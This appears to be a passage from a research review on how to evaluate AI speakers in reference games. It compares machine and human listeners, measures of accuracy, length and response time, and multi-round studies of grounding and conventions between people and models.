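The study also shows why accuracy on ordinary descriptions does not establish that a machine listener is safe to train against. Every listener in the group was at least 92% accurate on normal captions, and the overconfidence appeared only when a speaker searched for it.

### Training against a machine can still help people

This kind of training can cause drift, but it doesn't always. *Discriminability objective for training descriptive captions* (2018) found that rewarding a captioner for success with a machine listener also made its captions more useful to people, although less fluent.

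The captioner that Dessì and colleagues trained against CLIP gives clearer evidence. People picked the target from ten similar images 36.2% of the time with the original captioner's text, 47.6% with the trained captioner's, and 42.8% with web captions written by people. Switching from the original captioner to the trained one raised CLIP's own accuracy by a similar amount, from 82.5% to 94.4% with 100 candidates. With 500 image sets per caption type, the trained captioner's gain over the original with human listeners is too large to be chance, but its lead over the human-written captions could be chance.

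Several things probably limited the drift. CLIP had learned a great deal of ordinary English from 400 million pairs of images and texts. The captioner was fluent from the start, and training changed it in very small steps. Dessì and colleagues suggest alternating between several machine listeners to make it harder for a speaker to exploit one.

CLIP was still an imperfect guide to human understanding. It did about equally well with the original captioner's text and with human-written captions (82.5% and 81.6%), but people did better with the human-written captions. The human test used fewer and more similar images, which may explain part of the difference.

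### GuessWhich

Chattopadhyay, Yadav and colleagues (2017), in *Evaluating Visual Conversational Agents via Cooperative Human-AI Games*, asked whether an AI that had improved by practising with another AI would also be a better partner for people. Earlier researchers had trained two models to play a guessing game in which one answered questions about a secret image and the other asked the questions and tried to identify it. The models first learned to imitate human conversations (supervised learning). They then practised together, earning rewards when the questioner's guess got closer to the image (reinforcement learning), which made them much better at the game.

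In GuessWhich, a person replaces the AI questioner. A game goes like this:

1. The person and the AI both see a one-sentence caption of the secret image, which another model has written. The person makes a first guess from a pool of similar images.
2. In each of nine rounds, the person asks a question, the AI answers, and the person guesses again without learning whether the guess is right.
3. After the ninth round, the person clicks on one image after another until they find the right one.

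The score is the number of clicks in the last step, which is the secret image's rank among the person's guesses. The average over games is the mean rank, and lower is better. Unlike listener accuracy, it gives credit for near misses. One very bad game can dominate the mean rank, so Chattopadhyay and colleagues also reported the mean reciprocal rank, the average of 1 divided by the rank. Ranks of 1, 2 and 15 have the same mean as three ranks of 6, but their mean reciprocal rank is 0.52 instead of 0.17, because a correct first guess scores at least twice as much as a later one.

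Twenty-eight people each played ten games with the supervised AI, and another 28 each played ten with the reinforcement-trained one, for a total of 560 games. Each person played only ten games because people who know an AI well get better at predicting its answers. Players earned $5 plus up to $3 in bonuses.

People needed 6.86 guesses on average with the supervised AI and 7.19 with the reinforcement-trained one, a difference that was not statistically significant (p = 0.44). The mean reciprocal ranks, 0.27 and 0.25, also slightly favoured the supervised AI, although the paper's text describes the reinforcement-trained one as ahead on this measure. Players rated the two about equally on six qualities, including accuracy and fluency. Chattopadhyay and colleagues concluded that AI agents' progress in playing with each other does not seem to predict their progress in playing with humans.

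Their own results for AI questioners make that conclusion less convincing. The table gives the mean rank for each combination:

| Questioner | Supervised answerer | Reinforcement-trained answerer |
|---|---|---|
| Person | 6.9 | 7.2 |
| Supervised AI | 5.6 | 5.3 |
| Reinforcement-trained AI | 4.7 | 4.7 |

Replacing both supervised models with reinforcement-trained ones reduces the number of guesses from 5.6 to 4.7, and replacing only the questioner has the same effect. Replacing the answerer reduces the number by 0.3 when the questioner is supervised and not at all when it is reinforcement-trained. Most of the improvement was therefore in the questioner, the role that people took over in GuessWhich. The answerer had barely improved, so its human partners had little to gain from its reinforcement training.

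The study was also too small to detect such an improvement. The 95% margins on the two human averages are about 0.5 guesses each, so the margin on their difference is about 0.8. The reinforcement-trained AI could have needed from 0.4 fewer guesses to 1.1 more, a range that includes the 0.3-guess reduction seen with the supervised AI questioner. If the researchers computed the margins as though all games were independent, the true range is wider, because each person played ten games and all the games used the same ten pools of images.

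GuessWhich shows that testing with a machine can overestimate how quickly people will find the image. The best AI questioner found it in 4.7 guesses, while people questioning the same answerers needed about seven.

### Listeners from the speaker's own family

A listener that comes from the same model as the speaker may understand wording that people don't, even if the two never trained together. In *Investigating the Development of Task-Oriented Communication in Vision-Language Models*, Carmeli, Paradise and colleagues (2026) had GPT-4o describe one of ten computer-generated flags. Fifteen people and four models, including GPT-4o itself, tried to pick the flag it had described.

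When GPT-4o wrote ordinary descriptions of up to five words, people picked the right flag 85% of the time and the model listeners averaged 80%. In another condition, GPT-4o first invented a compact vocabulary for the flags, which the listeners did not see, and then sent a single word. People were right 43% of the time and the model listeners averaged 47%. In one of the paper's examples, GPT-4o coined "Trianglora" for a triangle with a sunburst at the top, and a person could probably guess the triangle but not the sunburst.

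On average, the models look like good substitutes, but individual models differed widely. With ordinary descriptions, GPT-4o scored 97% and Pixtral, an open model from Mistral, scored 40%. With single words, scores ranged from 71% for GPT-4o to 24% for Pixtral. A researcher has to choose a particular listener, and an average of very good and very bad ones is a poor guide to how any of them performs. With only 15 people, differences of four or five points could also be due to chance.

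GPT-4o beat people by 12 points on ordinary descriptions and by 28 on single words. Carmeli and colleagues suggest that GPT-4o may be better at the task in general, or better at decoding messages from a similar model. Qwen's scores support the second explanation, because it nearly matched GPT-4o on ordinary descriptions (93%) but scored only 48% on single words, much closer to the human score.

Going from ordinary descriptions to single words lowered people's scores by 42 points and GPT-4o's by only 26. A developer who used GPT-4o to test whether messages could be shorter would have underestimated the drop for human listeners.

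### How well models understand people's descriptions

Researchers can also test machine listeners on descriptions that people wrote for other people. How closely machines match human listeners depends on the pictures. Junker and colleagues tested nine open models on the colour games, where human listeners scored 90.0% with single patches and 92.7% with grids of nine colours. The best model, Qwen2-VL-72B, came close with patches (87.5%) but scored far lower with grids (66.5%). None of the others scored above 46% on grids, and the smallest was at chance.

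Larger models were not always better listeners. A LLaVA model with 34 billion parameters scored 80.3% on color patches, while one with 72 billion scored 62.3%. Models also made mistakes when a word fitted two patches. In one game, the speaker said "orange" when two patches could be called orange, though most people would have called one of them red. Human listeners chose the other patch, but every LLaVA model chose wrongly.

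*LVLMs are Bad at Overhearing Human Referential Communication* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2025) used longer conversations. Ten pairs of students had talked to each other to match pictures of dogs and baskets, with four rounds for each. Seven models read the transcripts and had to find the ten targets among 13 pictures. The students had matched every picture correctly. The three strongest models, GPT-4o, Gemini 2.0 Flash and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, averaged between 45.8% and 76.5% accuracy, depending on the model, the pictures and the round. The open models never averaged more than 42.8%.

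Comparing the models with the students is unfair, because the students could ask questions and the models could only read. People who overhear a conversation also do worse than those taking part. In a 1989 experiment by Michael Schober and Herbert Clark, overhearers matched about 80% of the pictures in the first round and 90% by the fourth, while those who started listening in the third round matched 68% to 73%. The strongest models' best scores are close to the lower of these figures. But the 1989 experiment used different materials, and Wang and colleagues did not test human overhearers on the dogs and baskets.

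Some of the models' difficulty came from the format. GPT-4o gained 15.8 points on dogs and Qwen2.5-VL-32B gained 17.0 on baskets when they received the conversation about one picture at a time instead of the full transcript. When the pictures were shuffled, the middle half of GPT-4o's and Gemini's scores for the same conversation typically spanned about 20 points. These results are reasons to give a model listener one description at a time and average its scores over several picture orders.

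A machine listener can also find the target in a different way from people. The 2025 study *Context informs pragmatic interpretation in vision-language models* gave people and four open models the messages from old tangram games. Without earlier messages, the models scored only slightly above chance (8.3%), while people did well from the start. After reading earlier rounds of the same game, with the answers, most of the models reached about 80% accuracy.

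That improvement came largely from matching text. When the earlier messages came from other games, accuracy stayed between 30% and 50%. One model, Llama 3.2, usually did better without any pictures. A listener that matches text can show only whether a new description resembles an old one, not whether it fits a picture. The models also had an advantage because, unlike people, they saw the right answer for every earlier message.

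All three studies used models from 2025 or earlier, and the strongest models of 2026 may be much better listeners. That wouldn't necessarily make them better substitutes for people, because a model that understands descriptions that confuse people would make a speaker seem to communicate better than it does, as GPT-4o did with the flags.

### How to check a machine listener

Matching people's average accuracy is weak evidence that a machine listener can replace them. Suppose a machine and a person each find the target for 80% of the descriptions, but their mistakes are unrelated. They will both be right on 64% and both be wrong on 4%, so their results match on only 68%. The machine's mistakes therefore don't help predict which descriptions a person would find confusing.

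Researchers therefore need to compare the machine with people description by description. Because a single click is noisy, several people should judge each description. Researchers can then divide the people into two random halves and correlate the two halves' results. This split-half correlation shows how much agreement to expect from a good substitute. In the tangram study, when people and models read the messages in their original order, the split-half correlation was 0.42, while the correlations between models and people ranged from 0.10 to 0.27.

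Agreement on individual descriptions also determines how many human clicks a machine can save. If a researcher combines a small human sample with a very large machine one, the machine's scores can reduce the variance of the human average by a factor of

1 − r²

where *r* is the correlation between human and machine results on single trials. If *r* is 0.3, the researcher can do without nine human clicks in every hundred. If it is 0.9, the saving is 81.

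If the goal is only to rank speakers, the machine needs to put them in the same order as people do, even if its scores are too high or too low. Wright and Suhr's Qwen listener scored well below human listeners but still ranked the success-trained speaker above the best gaze-trained one. To test properly whether the rankings match, researchers need several speakers of different quality and style, including human writers. Lazaridou and colleagues used a fixed listener whose scores tracked those of human listeners well overall, but it scored lower with randomly picked human-written captions (72%) than with captions from one version of the captioner (77%). Human listeners scored higher with the human-written captions, 81% to 77%.

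The listener should also come from a different model family than the speaker and any listener used in training. Wang and colleagues would not have noticed the drift toward nonsense in 2021 without a second listener. Two families can still share habits, because developers train most models on similar text and images, so several listeners are safer than one. If they disagree about a speaker, its descriptions are good candidates for a human test.

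Finally, people need to judge the finished speakers, even if the machine listener passed every earlier check. Training against a listener changes the descriptions it receives, and choosing the speaker with the highest machine score favours the one whose score is most inflated by the machine's mistakes. When Lazaridou and colleagues retrained their speakers against the fixed listener, the top two scored 93% and 88% with that listener, but 86% and 87% with people.

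## What does accuracy miss about length, time and effort?

Listener accuracy is the same for a 37-word description and a 4-word description if both lead to the target. For one photograph in the study by Wright and Suhr, a person wrote "bowl on bottom left", while one of the trained speakers used 37 words for the same bowl. Across all the photographs, listeners found 85.0% of the targets from that speaker's descriptions, five percentage points more than from those of the best gaze-trained speaker, but they took over four seconds longer on average.

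The principle of least collaborative effort, proposed by Clark and Wilkes-Gibbs in 1986, holds that partners try to minimise the total work that both of them do before they accept that the listener has understood. Clark and Brennan (1991), in *Grounding in Communication*, prefer it to an older principle of least effort, under which speakers should say what their listener needs to understand them easily, and no more. They argue that the older principle doesn't fit real conversation, because speakers are short of time, make mistakes and often don't know what the other person will understand. One speaker in a tangram game tried "the person ice skating that has two arms?", raising their voice at the end to ask whether that was enough. Asking took less work overall than searching for a perfect phrase.

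Davies (2006) coded the effort that people put into their utterances in a set of dialogues and found more support for the idea that speakers save their own effort than for the idea that partners save effort jointly.

Even a selfish human speaker has a reason to be brief, because talking takes time. A model can add twenty words in a moment, but the listener still has to read them all. Training can make this worse. Vaduguru and colleagues cite earlier findings that reinforcement learning from human feedback, a common way of training chatbots, makes their answers longer.

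### Rewarding the shortest description that works

Vaduguru and colleagues built the cost of words into the training of their speaker. They had two models play simulated games and compared several descriptions of the same target:

1. The software picks four images and a target.
2. The speaker model writes four descriptions of the target. It sees all the images and the record of earlier trials.
3. A listener model, also built from Gemma-3-12B, guesses the target from each description.
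4. The shortest description that led to a correct guess is the winner. The software pairs it with every description that was longer or led to a wrong guess.
5. The software adds one of the four trials to the record at random and moves on to the next target, for 20 trials in all.

Suppose the speaker writes "a red mug with white spots", "a spotted mug on a table", "the spotted mug" and "red mug", and the listener gets only the last one wrong. "The spotted mug" wins because it is the shortest description the listener got right. It forms a pair with each of the others, and training makes the winner in each pair more likely and the loser less likely.

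Vaduguru and colleagues' method puts success before brevity, so they didn't have to decide how many words a correct guess is worth. The method never compares a description with an earlier one of the same image, but the speaker still learned to shorten its descriptions during a game, probably because a short label often works once the listener has seen a fuller description.

The researchers recruited 65 people to play with photographs and 60 to play with tangrams, which yielded 126 and 120 games respectively after exclusions. The comparison speaker was either a version trained only for success or a model without this kind of training. The table shows the changes over the course of a game with the main speaker, and how much faster listeners responded by the fourth repetition of an image.

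| | Photographs | Tangrams |
|---|---|---|
| Message length | 41% shorter | 29% shorter |
| Success | about 15% higher | 27% higher |
| Response time | 52% faster | 35% faster |

The abstract gives the gain in success on photographs as 15% and the introduction as 16%. A 27% gain on tangrams would take a speaker from 70% accuracy to 89% if it is a proportional increase, or to 97% if it is in percentage points. It is also unclear whether response times are compared with the start of the game or with a speaker that doesn't adapt. Listeners get faster as they come to know the images, so a comparison with the start of the game would count some of the listeners' own learning as the speaker's effect.

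The version trained only for success was more accurate than the main speaker, but its messages were much longer and grew by 7% over the game. Vaduguru and colleagues used machine listeners, not people, to test the version trained only for brevity. Its accuracy on photographs fell to near chance with GPT-5-mini as the listener. People would probably have done no better, because the training didn't reward being understood.

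The size of the gain depends on the starting model. When the researchers trained Pixtral-12B in the same way, its messages to GPT-5-mini shrank by only 13.4%, from 8.95 words to 7.74. They had not tuned the training settings for Pixtral, so the method may be able to do better.

### Timing the listener

Response time measures effort more directly than word count does. Vaduguru and colleagues timed listeners from when the description appeared until they clicked, pausing the clock if they switched to another browser tab. They compared speakers on the last repetition of each image, when listeners already knew the pictures and the speaker's wording.

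People responded faster to the main speaker than to either comparison speaker, with both photographs and tangrams. The researchers used Welch's t-test, which may overstate the certainty because each listener gave several responses. The differences on photographs are probably too large for this to matter (p < 0.00002 in both comparisons). The tangram comparison with the untrained model is less certain, with p = 0.001 and only 25 games for that model.

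Listeners' opinions showed less difference between the models than their response times did. On photographs, they rated all the models highly and had no clear preference, even though they responded faster to one.

In Wright and Suhr's study, listeners heard the descriptions, so length and time were closely linked. Between the least wordy trained speaker (2.0 words) and the wordiest (24.4 words), each extra word added about a third of a second. Many of the wordiest speaker's words came too late to help, because listeners clicked before the audio had finished in 45% of its trials, compared with 5% for human-written descriptions. Readers could skim the same text, so spoken and written descriptions need separate timings.

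Response time is misleading on its own, because a listener who gives up and guesses is fast. Timing only the correct clicks doesn't solve this, since it leaves out many of the descriptions that people struggled with. A few very slow responses can also distort an average, so researchers should report the median as well.

### Reporting accuracy and effort together

The safest report has separate columns for accuracy, length and time. Readers can then decide which measures matter for their purpose, but they may find it hard to compare nine speakers on three measures.

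Wright and Suhr plot accuracy against length, which makes the comparison easier. A speaker is a poor choice if another speaker's descriptions are both shorter and more accurate. This rules out five of their nine machine speakers, including the original Molmo-7B. Among the other four, going from the shortest to the next adds 2.0 words and 8.7 points of accuracy. The next step adds 5.5 words and 4.5 points, and the last adds 8.6 words and 6.0 points. Human-written descriptions are more accurate than those of all nine machine speakers and shorter than those of all but one.

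Wright and Suhr also combine accuracy and length into a single number, the distance to human performance:

d = √( max(0, (A_human − A) / (A_human − A_base))² + max(0, (L − L_human) / (L_base − L_human))² )

A is the speaker's accuracy and L its average length in words. The subscript "human" marks the values for human-written descriptions, and "base" marks those for Molmo-7B before further training. Each fraction is 0 for a speaker that matches people and 1 for one that matches Molmo-7B. The max(0, …) means a speaker gets no extra credit for being shorter or more accurate than people. The formula then squares the two fractions, adds them and takes the square root, so Molmo-7B always scores √2, or about 1.41. Lower scores are better.

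The best gaze-trained speaker has an accuracy term of (92.5 − 80.0)/(92.5 − 75.2) = 0.72 and a length term of (9.5 − 3.4)/(15.4 − 3.4) = 0.51, so d = 0.88, the best score of the nine.

Very different speakers can get similar scores. One speaker scores 1.07 with 77.7% accuracy and 11.0 words, and another scores 1.08 with 73.9% accuracy and 4.4 words. Listeners took more than three seconds longer to find the target with the first speaker.

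The formula also gives length a weight that nobody chose, because the weight depends on Molmo-7B's results. Molmo-7B is 17.3 points less accurate than people and uses 12.0 more words, so each extra word counts as much as 1.4 points of accuracy. With this weight, the most accurate machine speaker scores 1.29, which is worse than the best gaze-trained speaker's 1.11, even though the gaze-trained speaker is less accurate than Molmo-7B. If Molmo-7B had been just as accurate but had used 27.4 words instead of 15.4, each extra word would have counted half as much. The most accurate speaker would then score 0.72 and the best gaze-trained speaker 0.77, reversing their order.

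Noise is another problem when the base model's accuracy is already close to that of people. On the RefOI photographs where the target is the only object of its kind, the gap is only 5.2 points, so a chance difference of three points changes the accuracy term by 0.58. On the RefCOCO objects that are not people, the gap is 30.7 points, and the same difference changes the term by 0.10.

Faults in the listener also affect a combined score. During development, Wright and Suhr used a version of *d* with a machine listener, and the speaker that ranked first on this version ranked fifth with human listeners.

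A weight that readers can interpret would be more useful. One option is to add up the listener's time and the cost of mistakes:

total cost = time + (1 − A) · c

Here *c* is the number of seconds lost to a wrong pick. Wright and Suhr's most accurate machine speaker takes 3.66 seconds longer per trial than the one that averages 4.0 words, and its listeners make 10.5 fewer mistakes per 100 trials. The longer descriptions therefore save time overall if *c* is more than 3.66/0.105, or about 35 seconds. Someone who clicked on the wrong photo in an album would lose less time than that, but someone who ordered the wrong spare part would lose more. The result is approximate because the published times cover only correct clicks.

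### When extra words save effort

Extra words can also make a listener's job easier. People often say "the small blue pin" when "the small pin" would be enough, and Degen, Hawkins and colleagues (2019), in *When redundancy is useful*, offer an explanation. Their model extends Frank and Goodman's by also counting the cost of the words, so a speaker chooses words by their utility:

U = β₁ · ln P(target | words) − β₂ · cost(words)

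P is the probability that the imaginary literal listener picks the target, and the two β values set how much clarity and cost matter. Suppose the target is a small blue pin and the distractors are a big blue pin and a big red one. If "small" is either true or false of each pin, it identifies the target with certainty, and "blue" adds cost but no information.

Degen and colleagues instead assume that words fit objects to different degrees. Suppose "small" fits the small pin with strength 0.8 and each of the two big pins with 0.2, while "blue" fits blue pins with 0.99 and the red one with 0.01. "Small" alone then gives the small pin a probability of 0.8/(0.8 + 0.2 + 0.2), or 67%. If the strengths multiply, "small blue" raises this to 80%.

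Adding an unnecessary size word helps less than adding an unnecessary colour word. If the target is a small blue pin and the other two pins are red, one small and one big, "blue" alone gives 98% accuracy, and "small blue" gives 99%. The model therefore predicts that people will add unnecessary colours more often than unnecessary sizes, and they do.

*The social basis of referential communication* (Jara-Ettinger and Rubio-Fernández, 2022) argues that speakers choose words to shorten the listener's visual search. Its model simulates a listener who looks for the object while the words arrive, and assumes that people can spot a colour from the corner of their eye but must look straight at an object to judge its material. An earlier conference abstract, *A computational model of reference production based on listener visual-search costs* (Jara-Ettinger and Rubio-Fernandez, 2021), reports that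 the model's predictions correlated at 0.93 with people's ratings of how natural descriptions sounded, compared with 0.70 for a model that penalised length. The descriptions that people preferred also led listeners to the target faster (r = −0.88).

Evidence from listeners matters more for evaluating an AI speaker. In *When more is more* (Rehrig, Cullimore and colleagues, 2021), 48 people searched photographs of indoor scenes for an object that was the only one of its kind. The instruction was either plain ("Find the lamp"), or it added a colour ("Find the black lamp") or a location ("Find the lamp on the upper left"). People took 1,910 milliseconds on average after the plain instruction, 1,790 with the colour and 1,265 with the location. Only the gain from the location was statistically significant. In a second experiment, the location was relative to another object, as in "on the shelf",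 and it did not reliably shorten the search.

These times exclude the time spent reading the extra words, because timing started when the photograph appeared, after people had read the instruction. Reading "on the upper left" takes about a second at an ordinary pace, which is longer than the 645 milliseconds the phrase saved. Extra words are more likely to save time overall when people can search while they listen. A fair test of an AI's longer descriptions should start timing when the description begins.

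Redundant words can also slow people down. "The blue cup" doesn't help if everything on the table is blue. Speakers also add words for reasons other than helping with the search. In *Search Efficiency Drives Reference Production Across Modalities, But Colour Is Special* (Giles, Rubio-Fernandez and Mollica, 2026), 72 people described baseball bats by their colour or by the sound they made on landing, which revealed their material. People added a redundant detail more often when it was easier to perceive than the necessary one. But they favoured colour more than this could explain, and a second experiment with 97 people ruled out two common explanations, that colour stands out more and that colour words are easier to produce. A model trained on human text may have picked up the same habit and mention colours even when they don't help.

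### Length and specificity

A long description can contain very little information. Kapur, Hawkins and Kreiss (2026), in *When More Words Say Less*, took human captions for 5,000 photographs and had GPT-4o-mini lengthen them in two ways. One version padded the caption without adding information, turning a nine-word sentence about three girls playing a video game into 23 words. The other combined details from five people's captions of the same photograph, such as the make of the console. Thirty people compared descriptions of matched length and preferred the detailed ones to the padded ones.

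To measure specificity, Kapur and colleagues used CLIP to score each description against its own photograph and the 4,999 others. The right photograph ranked 12.2 on average for the detailed versions, 26.8 for the original captions and 34.2 for the padded ones, where 1 is best. The padded captions may have done worse than the originals partly because CLIP had probably seen the originals in training.

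They also found that the way a prompt limits length affects how specific the descriptions are. When asked to be as concise as possible, GPT-4o-mini wrote shorter and slightly more specific descriptions. The descriptions it wrote under a 200-character limit were less specific than the concise ones, even at the same length.

That result seems to conflict with the lower accuracy Ma and colleagues found when they prompted GPT-4o to be brief, but the tasks differ. Kapur and colleagues didn't run a game with listeners, and their distractors were thousands of mostly unrelated photographs, which a few well-chosen nouns can rule out. Most of the photographs Ma and colleagues used contained look-alikes, and the words a model drops to be brief may be the ones needed to tell them apart.

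It is hard to judge by eye which words a listener doesn't need. For 50 targets, Wright and Suhr counted an average of 13.35 unnecessary words in Molmo-7B's descriptions and 3.26 in those of another speaker, whose descriptions averaged 4.0 words. By that count, the second speaker used less than one necessary word per description, yet listeners found the target about three quarters of the time. Researchers could test the doubtful words by deleting them and giving the shortened descriptions to new listeners. If accuracy and response time stay the same, the words were padding. If listeners still find the target but take longer, the words were redundant but helped them find it faster.

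## What changes when the pair can talk and play many rounds?

The number of words a listener needs also depends on what the two players have already said to each other. Once a pair has agreed to call a tangram "the ice skater", they can keep using those three words, while a stranger may not know which figure they mean. If players can reply to each other or see the same items again, researchers can also check whether they sort out misunderstandings and remember how they did it.

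### Grounding and repair

Clark and Wilkes-Gibbs argued against what they called the literary model of reference, in which people refer to things as if they were writing for distant readers. The speaker produces a phrase that is enough to identify the target, and the listener has no influence on it. A one-shot game has this structure. In conversation, they argued, speaker and listener share the responsibility and go through two steps:

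1. The speaker presents a description, such as "the dog that just barked".
2. The listener accepts it by nodding, saying "yes" or simply letting the conversation move on.

A listener who can't accept the description says so. She may not have heard all of it, she may think the thing is a toy rather than a dog, or she may see two dogs and ask "Which one?" The speaker then has to fix the problem before the pair goes on, which is called repair. Listeners sometimes help with the description. In one example, the speaker hesitated over what a tree had, the listener suggested "tent worms", and the speaker agreed.

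Grounding is the wider process in which a pair tries to establish the mutual belief that the listener has understood well enough for current purposes (Clark and Schaefer, 1989, *Contributing to Discourse*). A surgeon asking for an instrument needs more certainty than someone pointing out a cloud. Whatever the pair grounds becomes part of their common ground, the knowledge they both have and know they share.

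In the 1986 tangram game, matchers accepted only 18% of the first descriptions straight away. The pairs needed further conversation for the other 82%, and a one-shot game does not allow it.

Repair works only if the speaker can tell that something has gone wrong. *Referential Uncertainty in Human-AI Collaboration* (Poelitz, Doshi-Velez and Lindley, 2026) studied this with the AI as the listener. A person sees a pattern of four puzzle pieces and tells the AI which pieces to place, and the AI chooses from 24 similar pieces that the person cannot see. GPT-4.1, GPT-5 and GPT-5.5 asked for clarification on only 3.5% to 16.7% of the instructions, although their error rate rose from 0% with the most detailed instructions to 77% with vague ones.

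The researchers then showed 210 people recorded exchanges and asked whether the AI had picked the right piece. Given only the AI's original message, which often repeated the person's vague wording, people accepted 78% of the wrong placements and could not tell correct placements from wrong ones. When the message also described the chosen piece precisely and expressed doubt when the placement was wrong, people accepted 36% of the wrong placements and still accepted 74% of the correct ones.

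The researchers had used the answer key to decide where to add the hedges. When they used the model's own uncertainty instead, the hedges appeared in the wrong places too often to help people decide. Participants also couldn't ask the AI anything, so the 78% may overstate how many errors would survive a live conversation.

### Conventions and how to measure them

A pair that sees the same item again can build on the description that worked. A long first description of a skater with outstretched arms becomes "the ice skater", and the matcher accepts it at once. This report calls such a label a convention. Many psychologists prefer "conceptual pact" and keep "convention" for words that a whole community uses.

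People tend to keep a label even when a simpler one would now do, but they don't necessarily use it with a new partner. Ji and colleagues found that agreeing on labels also affects how people describe things they have not discussed. They had 151 pairs describe the same tangrams before and after playing a game with other ones. Afterward, partners' descriptions were slightly more alike, and figures that looked more like the discussed ones got more similar labels. Partners seem to learn some of each other's way of seeing the shapes, as well as a list of names.

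Researchers usually follow accuracy, description length and lexical overlap, which is how much of the wording a pair reuses from one round to the next. Studies can define overlap differently. If a pair first says "rabbit, red eyes, feet" and later "red rabbit", dividing the shared words by the words in the new description gives 2/2, or 1. Jaccard similarity instead divides them by all the distinct words across the two descriptions, which gives 2/4, or 0.5. It therefore gives a pair that shortens its descriptions a lower score than a pair that repeats the same long sentence.

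### Overhearers

Schober and Clark's 1989 experiment with overhearers showed that someone who hears a whole conversation can still understand less than the person it is meant for. The theory of grounding predicts this because a conversation moves on when the matcher has understood. If the matcher already sees the figure as a dancer, the director stops describing it, and an overhearer who sees a bird cannot ask for more. Wilkes-Gibbs and Clark (1992) list this difference among the theory's confirmed predictions, along with partners' ability to use their common ground to hide what they are talking about from someone listening in.

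A person who judges recorded descriptions is therefore often closer to an overhearer than to a partner. This matters more when the descriptions come from a conversation, because a description from the fourth round may depend on the first three. A one-shot description is meant for any reader, so its judge lacks only the chance to reply. In a study described below, one human pair settled on "scary rodent" for a basket, and another pair referred to "the one we worked hard on last time". Both phrases worked for the partner, but the second would be useless to anyone else.

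Judging recordings from late rounds would therefore make human speakers look worse than they are and favour an AI that repeats a full description every time. To score a conversation, researchers should use the choices of the person who took part. They can also add overhearers as a separate group to measure how much of a pair's success depends on its shared history.

*Seeing Is Not Sharing* (Li, Gatt and Poesio, 2026) cites the 1989 study as evidence that overhearers overestimate their own understanding. It also reports that some vision-language models make a similar mistake when they read transcripts.

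### Baskets: accuracy falls when the AI speaks

Few studies have let people and AI models talk freely over several rounds. Zeng, Li and colleagues (2026), in *LVLMs and Humans Ground Differently in Referential Communication*, tested all four combinations of human and AI players. They modelled the task on the 1986 tangram game but used photographs of baskets, which have no obvious individual names. The speaker saw 12 baskets in order and described them one at a time. The listener had the same 12 baskets plus some spares, and tried to place the right ones in the matching positions. Both could send as many typed messages as they liked.

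The paper's text puts the number of spares at four, but its picture of the full set shows six. Each pair played four rounds with the same baskets in a new order each time, and the players kept their roles. The AI was OpenAI's GPT-5.2, with reasoning turned off so that it would reply quickly. After exclusions, 89 pairs remained.

| Speaker | Listener | Pairs | Accuracy in round 1 | Average change per round |
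|---|---|---|---|---|
| Person | Person | 32 | 80% | +4.0 points |
| AI | AI | 18 | 92% | −5.3 points |
| AI | Person | 17 | 85% | −15.3 points |
| Person | AI | 22 | lowest of the four | −1.1 points (not significant) |

Human pairs reached over 90% accuracy by the fourth round, using fewer words and turns over time. The AI speaker did as well as a human one in the first round, so a one-round test would have shown no problem, but its human listeners then did worse and worse. A steady fall of 15.3 points a round from 85% would bring accuracy to about 39% by the fourth round.

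The AI pairs used about three times as many words as the human pairs in the first round and did not use fewer in later rounds. An AI listener would typically repeat the speaker's whole description, while a human listener would write "got it". Pairs with a human speaker and an AI listener used more words and more turns than any other kind of pair, partly because the AI kept asking for unnecessary confirmation.

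Zeng and colleagues attribute part of the fall in accuracy to the AI speaker describing baskets in the wrong order after the first round. In one game, the AI described a basket shaped like a cat's head when the target was a different basket. In the next round, it described a basket the person had already placed. The person pointed this out, and the AI replied that the placement was correct. Other listeners asked questions at first and then seemed to give up.

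Errors of this kind can lower the accuracy score even when the listener understands every description. Suppose the speaker describes every basket clearly but in an order unrelated to the correct one. The listener will put each basket in the position the speaker named, and on average one of the 12 will be right by luck, a score of 8%. If this happened in a quarter of the games and the others stayed at 85%, the average would drop to about 66%.

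The score here depends on both whether the speaker describes the right basket and whether the listener finds the basket described. Researchers could separate the two by having someone who knows the set identify the basket in each description. Until then, the 15-point fall shows that GPT-5.2 was an unreliable partner in a long game, but not how hard its descriptions were to understand. Describing baskets in the wrong order doesn't explain the whole fall, because the AI speaker's wording also changed. In the third and fourth rounds, it reused less and less of its earlier wording with human listeners, so people had to work out new descriptions of baskets they already knew.

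### Tangrams: people and AI improve, but less together

In *LLMs and people both learn to form conventions* (Jones, Lombardi and colleagues, 2026), pairs played 50 trials with ten tangrams, each the target once in every block of ten. On each trial, the speaker sent a description and the listener chose a figure, then both saw whether the choice was right. The players swapped roles after every trial. The AI was GPT-5 at a low reasoning setting, and its prompt contained the instructions that the human players saw, plus the format for its replies.

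The final data came from 109 undergraduates. Another 59 did not finish, for instance because they or their partner disconnected, a common problem in long games with live partners.

| Pair | Accuracy in block 1 | Accuracy by block 5 | Words per description |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two people | 81% | 93% | from 20 to 6 |
| Person and AI | 54% | about 70% | about 30 by block 5 |
| Two AIs | 56% | 99% | from 58 to 56 |

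The AI pairs reached 86% in the second block and 99% by the fourth, beating the human pairs. The mixed pairs also improved, but still ended below where the human pairs had started.

Jones and colleagues used a smaller model to sort the players' descriptions of the figures. It classed 68% of those from human pairs as analogies, such as "the ice skater", but only 5% of those from AI pairs. The rest of the AI pairs' descriptions relied wholly or partly on geometry. Human speakers wrote longer messages to the AI than to other people. After a successful description, players generally reused more of its wording the next time, but the AI speaking to a person did not.

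To see whether style was the problem, the researchers rewrote the prompt, instructing GPT-5 to use analogies, keep its descriptions very short and shorten them as the game went on. They adjusted the prompt using games between two AIs until the descriptions looked human. Then they ran a second experiment with 32 human pairs, plus 39 people playing with the original AI and 39 with the humanlike one.

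With the new prompt, descriptions in the mixed pairs were not longer than those in human pairs, and accuracy was slightly higher than with the original prompt (p = 0.04). But the human pairs were still far more accurate (p < 0.001) and reused more of each other's words. Two AIs with the same prompt did very well together, so the prompt had not simply made the model a bad speaker. Jones and colleagues suggest that people and models see the figures differently, so a short label that is obvious to one may not be to the other. That would fit Ji and colleagues' finding that partners align on more than labels.

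The experiment does not test this explanation directly. Researchers could do so by having people and GPT-5 name each figure separately, then checking whether mixed pairs fail most often on the figures that people and GPT-5 name differently.

### What swapping roles does to the score

When players alternate between speaking and listening, as people do in ordinary conversation, each sees how the other describes things and can adopt the other's labels. Alternating roles also makes the accuracy of a human-AI pair harder to interpret. The 70% in the tangram study averages trials in which the person was the listener and trials in which the AI was. Accuracy could have been 70% in both directions, or 60% when the AI described and 80% when the person did. Only the trials with an AI speaker and a human listener measure how well the AI made itself understood.

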